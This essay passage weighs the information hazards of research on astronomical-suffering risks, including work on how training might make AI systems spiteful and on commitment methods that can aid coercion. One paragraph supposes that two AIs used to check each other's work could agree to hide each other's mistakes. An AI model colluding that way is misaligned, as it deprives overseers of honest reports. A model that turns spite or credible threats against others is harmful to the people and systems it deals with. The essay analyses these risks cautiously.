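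*S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, a 2021 essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that humanity could have a very large effect on suffering in either direction. Humanity might cause astronomical suffering, but it might also prevent some of the astronomical suffering that alien civilisations might cause. Discussions of s-risks usually consider only the suffering humanity might cause. The Center suggests looking for interventions that are robust in both cases, and tentatively concludes that, for many impartial value systems, it is safest to concentrate on improving the quality of humanity's future.

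The few dozen people who work on s-risks can have a large effect only by changing something that a lock-in would preserve, such as how the first powerful AI systems bargain. If they have that much influence, they could also use it badly, for example by persuading companies to adopt a flawed method. If they don't, they are unlikely to do great good or great harm. Supporters can still expect good effects to be more likely than bad ones, since people who aim at something usually do better than people who act at random. That expectation is reasonable where feedback comes quickly, as it does when researchers test which training methods make current models malicious, but much less so for work whose results will appear only after a lock-in.

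### Findings that help people who would cause suffering

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists more than thirty kinds. The table gives seven that bear on s-risks, with invented examples.

| Hazard | What creates the risk | Possible example in s-risk work |
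|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | A training recipe that reliably produces a cruel AI |
| Idea | A general idea, even without details | The suggestion that a certain kind of AI would give in to threats |
| Attention | Drawing notice to something already known | A popular ranking of the worst possible futures |
| Enemy | Information that strengthens an adversary | A study of which AI systems are easiest to threaten |
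| Commitment | Information that makes it harder to commit oneself | An AI learns of a threat it could otherwise have ignored |
| Signalling | What working on a subject suggests about the researcher | Able scientists avoid a subject that attracts cranks |
| Development | New abilities that come with progress in a field | Better bargaining methods that also serve extortion |

A harmful finding must go through several steps to cause suffering. It must leave the group that made it and reach someone who wants to threaten or hurt others. That person must have great power, or gain it later, and the finding must change what they do. If, to use invented numbers, the chances of these four steps are 50, 20, 5 and 10 percent, the chance of all four is 1 in 2,000. A group that publishes a hundred such findings would then face a total risk of nearly 5 percent. For a finding to do good, a company must likewise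 hear of it, believe it, act on it and then build one of the systems that matter.

There is no well-known case of s-risk research helping anyone to cause suffering, but this is weak reassurance. Nobody yet has the power to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and published findings will still be available when somebody does. Bostrom's historical examples come from weapons research. Military scientists develop a new weapon or tactic, the enemy copies it, and the scientists' own side has to fight against it in the next war. Sometimes rivals benefit without learning the details, since showing that a nuclear bomb was possible made it more likely that others would succeed in building one.

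Drawing attention to information can cause harm even when the information is already public. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of methods to search through, and that people narrow the search when they discuss their own greatest vulnerabilities. More accurate analysis gives an adversary more help. This is a problem for s-risk research, whose basic task is to identify the worst things that could happen. But cruel rulers have always known that they can threaten people with suffering, so explaining in general terms why s-risks matter adds little danger. The danger is greatest when a finding is both specific and new.

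Public writing also reaches AI systems, because companies train them on text from the web. Vetter and his colleagues found that stories about villains and domination were associated with the features that make models malicious, so detailed accounts of cruel AIs might add to the problem. Bostrom calls a harmful example that others imitate a template hazard. But novels, films and news reports already supply far more such examples than a few dozen s-risk researchers could write, and nobody has shown that the researchers' essays have any measurable effect.

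### Research on how AI systems become spiteful

A clearer example of the problem is the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) research on which training conditions might make an AI spiteful, meaning willing to accept a loss to make others worse off. According to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), staff first considered how a model's representation of its goals early in training affects its later behaviour. They then investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games leads to spite in other situations. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, gave grants for the work.

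In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, so one player can gain only what another loses. A little algebra shows why this might matter. Let *x* be the AI's payoff and *c* − *x* its opponent's. A self-interested AI maximises *x*. A spiteful AI also values its opponent's losses, so it maximises

*x* − *s*(*c* − *x*) = (1 + *s*)*x* − *sc*,

where *s* measures how spiteful it is. Since *s* and *c* are fixed, this is highest exactly when *x* is highest. The two AIs make the same choices and earn the same rewards, so the rewards alone can't push the training towards self-interest and away from spite.

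The difference appears in games where both players can gain. If an AI must choose between 5 units for each player and 4 for itself with nothing for its opponent, a self-interested AI takes the first option. For a spiteful AI with *s* = 1, the first option is worth 5 − 5 = 0 and the second 4 − 0 = 4, so it gives up one unit to deprive its opponent of five. Training on constant-sum games might produce either disposition or some mixture. Finding out which would require experiments, and CLR hasn't published its results.

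If such training does produce spite, AI companies would benefit from knowing. They could mix in games that reward cooperation, or test for spite before releasing a model. But someone who wanted a cruel AI could use the same finding to make one. Research that can serve harmful purposes as well as the intended ones is called dual-use.

The protective use probably matters more. Any company that trains AI systems by having them compete might create spite by accident, and nearly all such companies would want to avoid it. Few people would want to create spite deliberately, and those who did could use simpler methods, such as training a model on examples of cruelty. Published work on emergent misalignment shows that a small set of bad examples can make a model malicious in general. But deliberately created spite might be much worse, because nobody would be trying to correct the AI.

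As a hypothetical example, publishing the result might lower the chance that a leading company creates a spiteful AI by accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, but add a 0.3 percent chance that someone creates one on purpose. If the two cases are equally bad, publication reduces the expected harm by 0.7 points. If the deliberate case is five times as bad, publication adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points of harm and removes only 1, so the group should not publish.

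CLR describes the work as not yet published, which may mean only that it isn't finished. Either way, CLR has already made the idea public by naming the question, so it can now withhold only the details. What it publishes later will also reveal something about what it doesn't, because if a group regularly publishes reassuring results and withholds alarming ones, outsiders can guess that its unpublished results are alarming.

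### Attention that speeds up a dangerous technology

Advocates who warn that a technology could be catastrophic also tell people that it could be extremely powerful. Investors, engineers and governments may respond mainly to the second message. If they put more money and talent into the technology, it arrives sooner and there is less time to make it safe. People who do take the warning seriously may also speed it up, by trying to build the technology before somebody less careful does.

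A project that starts as a precaution can easily continue after the reason for it has gone. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, followed this pattern. Many of the scientists joined because they feared Hitler might get the bomb first. Bostrom thinks this fear was reasonable at the time, though it turned out to be unfounded. Richard Feynman, one of the physicists, later thought he had been right to join but had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that the Allies could defeat Germany without the bomb.

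Some people think warnings about AI had a similar effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in the subject, helping the AI company DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, which also became a leading developer. The s-risk field played a small part in this history because CLR advised its main funder, which invested in Anthropic that year.

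Altman's remark is weak evidence, because he had reasons to tease a prominent critic and nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the warnings. Neural networks were already becoming much better at recognising images and translating languages in the early 2010s, which would have attracted investors anyway. The warnings also led people to start safety research, and several companies hired teams to do it.

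In 2014, Tomasik guessed that the world spent about $1 million a year on working out how to control artificial general intelligence. He expected interest to grow somewhat even without the efforts then under way, and by late 2017 he thought this prediction had largely come true. If interest would have grown anyway, early advocates deserve less credit for the safety research and less blame for the race. But he also thought the most important result of early work might be to help the subject become mainstream, in which case they deserve more credit and more blame.

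Whether the tradeoff was worthwhile depends on what limits progress on safety. If advocacy shortened the time before advanced AI from 20 years to 18 but raised the average number of safety researchers from 50 to 500, it increased the total work from 1,000 researcher-years to 9,000. This looks very good if researchers can work in parallel on problems they already understand. It looks worse if they can't do the most useful work until the final systems exist, or if governments need the two lost years to agree on rules.

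Research on giving AI systems human values might also increase s-risks if it only almost succeeds. An AI with almost human values might fill the universe with minds that can suffer, while an AI with completely alien goals might have no reason to create them. So even if warnings about AI reduced the chance of human extinction, they may not have reduced the expected amount of suffering.

Publicity about s-risks seems less likely to speed up AI development than publicity about AI's power, since hardly anyone will invest in a technology because they have heard that it might cause astronomical suffering. The more plausible danger is that such publicity convinces a government that it must develop advanced AI first to keep a cruel rival from getting it.

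### Cooperation research that also helps coercion

People who want AI systems to avoid destructive conflict study how those systems can make believable promises, but the same methods can make threats believable. Suppose one AI threatens another with a loss of 100 units unless it hands over 30. The target does better by complying if it thinks the threat has more than a 30 percent chance of being carried out. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it refuses. A technique that lets AIs prove their commitments could raise the target's estimate to 90 percent, and it would then comply. The same technique would also let the two AIs make a binding agreement never to threaten each other.

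Knowledge can also expose an AI to threats that would otherwise have failed. Bostrom observes that blackmail can't work until the target knows about the incriminating information. He also describes a player of Chicken who wears a blindfold so that he can't swerve at the last moment, which persuades the other driver to give way. Both are commitment hazards, since learning more would make it harder to stand firm. If an AI never thinks about certain threats, nobody has a reason to make them. Teaching AI systems to reason carefully about threats may remove this protection, and an AI that reasons about them only moderately well might be worse off than one that does so very well or not at all.

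Better cooperation between AIs could also work against people. Companies may use one AI to check another's work, which depends on the checker reporting what it finds. Two AIs that are good at reaching agreements and trusting each other to keep them might agree to hide each other's mistakes. People are unlikely to want an AI that cooperates with everyone in every situation, so researchers need to ask who benefits from an agreement and who is harmed by it.

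Most of the evidence for these dangers comes from reasoning about simple games. The closest real example is the published algorithm for safe Pareto improvements, which is flawed but does no direct harm because companies haven't adopted it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant for measuring how well AI systems coerce others raises a dual-use concern, because people could use the measurements to train models to be either less or more coercive.

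Some methods are harder to misuse than others. A surrogate goal, which diverts threats towards something worthless, is mainly useful to the party under threat, while a general device for proving commitments is useful to anyone with a demand. A group worried about misuse could therefore publish work on surrogate goals more freely than work on commitment devices. Even a surrogate goal can invite threats, though, if it makes them easy to carry out.

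### A poor introduction to the subject

S-risks are a strange subject, and many people will form their opinion of it from the first thing they hear, which might be a lurid account of digital torture or the fact that some people in the field would prefer an empty universe to the future they expect. If AI safety researchers then see the field as eccentric or hostile, they may refuse to work on its questions, and companies may reject even cheap precautions because the field proposed them. S-risks would then be higher than if nobody had mentioned them.

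Bostrom describes how any subject that attracts cranks can lose good researchers. Serious academics avoid it for fear of looking foolish, and the ablest people and their funders choose more respectable subjects. Others stay but use elaborate formal methods or expensive equipment that cranks would find hard to imitate, even where simpler methods would teach them more. The same could happen in s-risk research, which relies heavily on game theory. Theorems about bargaining may impress academics who would dismiss an essay about suffering, but a group that chooses its questions to impress them will neglect some of the important ones.

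The way people describe a subject can also be harmful. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description triggers mental processes that a dry one would not. Graphic scenarios might distress potential supporters so much that they avoid the subject, and might interest the few readers who enjoy cruelty.

Ajantaival lists the field's association with particular ethical views as one of its main difficulties. He recommends focusing on goals that people with many different values share, such as avoiding escalating conflicts and improving how institutions form beliefs. Baumann also looks for common ground with other value systems. Emphasizing shared goals lowers the risk of a backlash but raises the risk of absorption, because a movement that talks mainly about those goals may recruit mainly people who care about them.

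It is hard to tell how much damage a bad introduction to s-risks would do. Research on hostility towards scientists who speak in public mostly examines the effects on those individuals, so it helps little in judging whether a whole field would suffer. Many academics dismissed AI safety for years before it became respectable, which shows that a field can recover, but one that expects a lock-in soon might not have that long. Silence is also risky, because a critic or novelist may explain s-risks before the people who know them best do.

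### Safeguards and their costs

The obvious response to these dangers is to be more careful about who learns what. In the spite example, a group could tell the leading AI companies privately instead of publishing. If this achieved 80 percent of the benefit and left only a tenth of the misuse, it would remove 0.8 points of harm and add 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, for a net gain of 0.65 points, compared with a loss of 0.5 from publishing. CLR already shares some work selectively. For example, it wrote summaries for its collaborators of internal research on preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade.

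How long secrecy can delay a finding depends on who else is working on the question. Another team published inoculation prompting in the same month as CLR's researchers, so withholding that result would have delayed it by a few weeks at most. Withholding a finding about strategy could delay it for years, because so few people study s-risks. Secrets also become harder to keep as a group grows. If each person who knows a secret has a 2 percent chance a year of letting it out, the chance that it gets out within five years is 40 percent with five people and 64 percent with ten.

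A clumsy attempt to keep a secret can do more harm than making no attempt. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may also conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom therefore considers milder responses, such as doing less research on certain questions. He thinks the best response is often to carry on as though there were no hazard, because the benefits of information are so large. Where partial information is the problem, the remedy may be to provide more information.

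Researchers can review findings before publication instead of keeping everything secret, but they aren't well prepared to do this alone. According to *Dangerous Science*, a book about the risks of research, American training in responsible conduct focuses on how scientists do and publish research, and covers what happens afterwards only superficially. The uses of research are also hard to predict. Bostrom adds that scholars are very likely to be biased towards thinking that their own field deserves support, and suggests that less prejudiced outsiders should take part in such decisions. But few outsiders are qualified to assess s-risk research, and showing them a dangerous finding spreads it further.

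When several groups hold the same result, the rule for combining their judgments strongly affects how often they wrongly publish or withhold it. Five groups might hold the same dangerous result, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each decides for itself, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will publish. If any one of them can veto publication, they will almost never release something dangerous. But if each also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe result dangerous, they will block 41 percent of the safe ones. If the majority decides, either mistake happens less than 1 percent of the time. These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful in a field where most people have worked together and read the same essays.

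Secrecy also does harm that grows over time. It keeps out critics. Maxime Riché, for example, could publicly question inoculation prompting only because the method was public. Talented people can't develop an interest in questions they have never heard of. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that in a culture of secrecy people gain status from access to deeper secrets and come to use this for personal advancement. A group that tells donors its best work is too dangerous to show may be right, but donors can't tell from that claim whether the group has any good work.

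Slow growth is another safeguard. It gives a group time to pass on its norms, and a smaller group has fewer people who might misuse or mishandle what they know. DiGiovanni similarly suggested in his 2023 guide that targeted work might be preferable to broad work to the extent that it avoids accidentally changing many features of the future. But a small group does less good, has fewer people to notice its mistakes and may not be ready in time. If it waits for ideal recruits, others could settle how AI systems will behave before it can contribute.

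### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows how large the possible harm must be before capacity building stops being worthwhile. Let *a* be the share of capacity that stays on purpose and *V* the good that each unit of it does. Let *h* be the share that raises the risk and *H* the harm that each such unit does. If *C* is the cost of a unit of capacity, the net value is

*aV* − *hH* − *C*.

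The rest has no effect on s-risks. The same unit can count towards both shares, since a researcher who keeps working to reduce s-risks might still publish something dangerous. Tomasik reasons similarly about people who move between causes. If a cause is useless in itself but 5 percent of its recruits move to a good one, recruiting for it is about 5 percent as good as recruiting for the good cause directly. People who move into harmful work count the same way in the formula, but with the opposite sign.

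As an illustration, if *a* = 0.3, *V* = 10, *h* = 0.1 and *C* = 1, the net value is 3 − 0.1*H* − 1, or 2 − 0.1*H*. The strategy is worthwhile only if *H* is below 20, so a harmful unit must do less than twice as much harm as a useful unit does good. If *H* could lie anywhere from 10 to 30, the net value ranges from +1 to −1. Someone whose best guess is 18 should go ahead, with an expected gain of 0.2, but someone who keeps the whole range can't tell whether capacity building is better than doing nothing.

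The next table shows how the answer changes with the two shares, keeping *V* at 10 and *C* at 1.

| Case | *a* | *h* | Break-even *H* | Net value if *H* = 10 | Net value if *H* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | +1 | −1 |
| Fewer people stay on purpose | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Half as much capacity does harm | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Both shares fall | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

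A safeguard that halves the harmful share without other effects makes the strategy worthwhile across the whole range. But secrecy might also reduce the useful share, because it discourages recruits and hides mistakes. In the last row, *a* falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the break-even point returns to 20. This halves both the possible gain and the possible loss, but the group is no closer to knowing whether its work does more good than harm. If *a* had fallen only to 0.25, the break-even point would have been 30, and the strategy would not do net harm at any value in the range.

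Averages can also hide a reason to grow slowly. An average useful share of 0.3 might come from an early group of committed people with a share of 0.5 and an equally large later group with a share of 0.1. With the other figures unchanged, the early group is worth 4 − 0.1*H* per unit, which is positive if *H* is below 40. The later group is worth 1 − 0.1*H* − 1, or −0.1*H*, which is negative for any harm above zero. A funder who looked only at the average might pay for both groups when only the first does good overall.

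The formula depends only on the product of *h* and *H*, so a one in ten chance of 20 units of harm counts the same as a one in a thousand chance of 2,000 units. After a hundred units of capacity, the first risk would almost certainly have caused harm at least once, while the second would still have a 90 percent chance of having caused none. A clean record is therefore good evidence against frequent, moderate harm, provided that somebody would have noticed it, but almost no evidence against a rare disaster. To learn about rare disasters, a group would have to track near misses, such as a private document that reached the wrong reader or a company that almost installed a flawed bargaining method.
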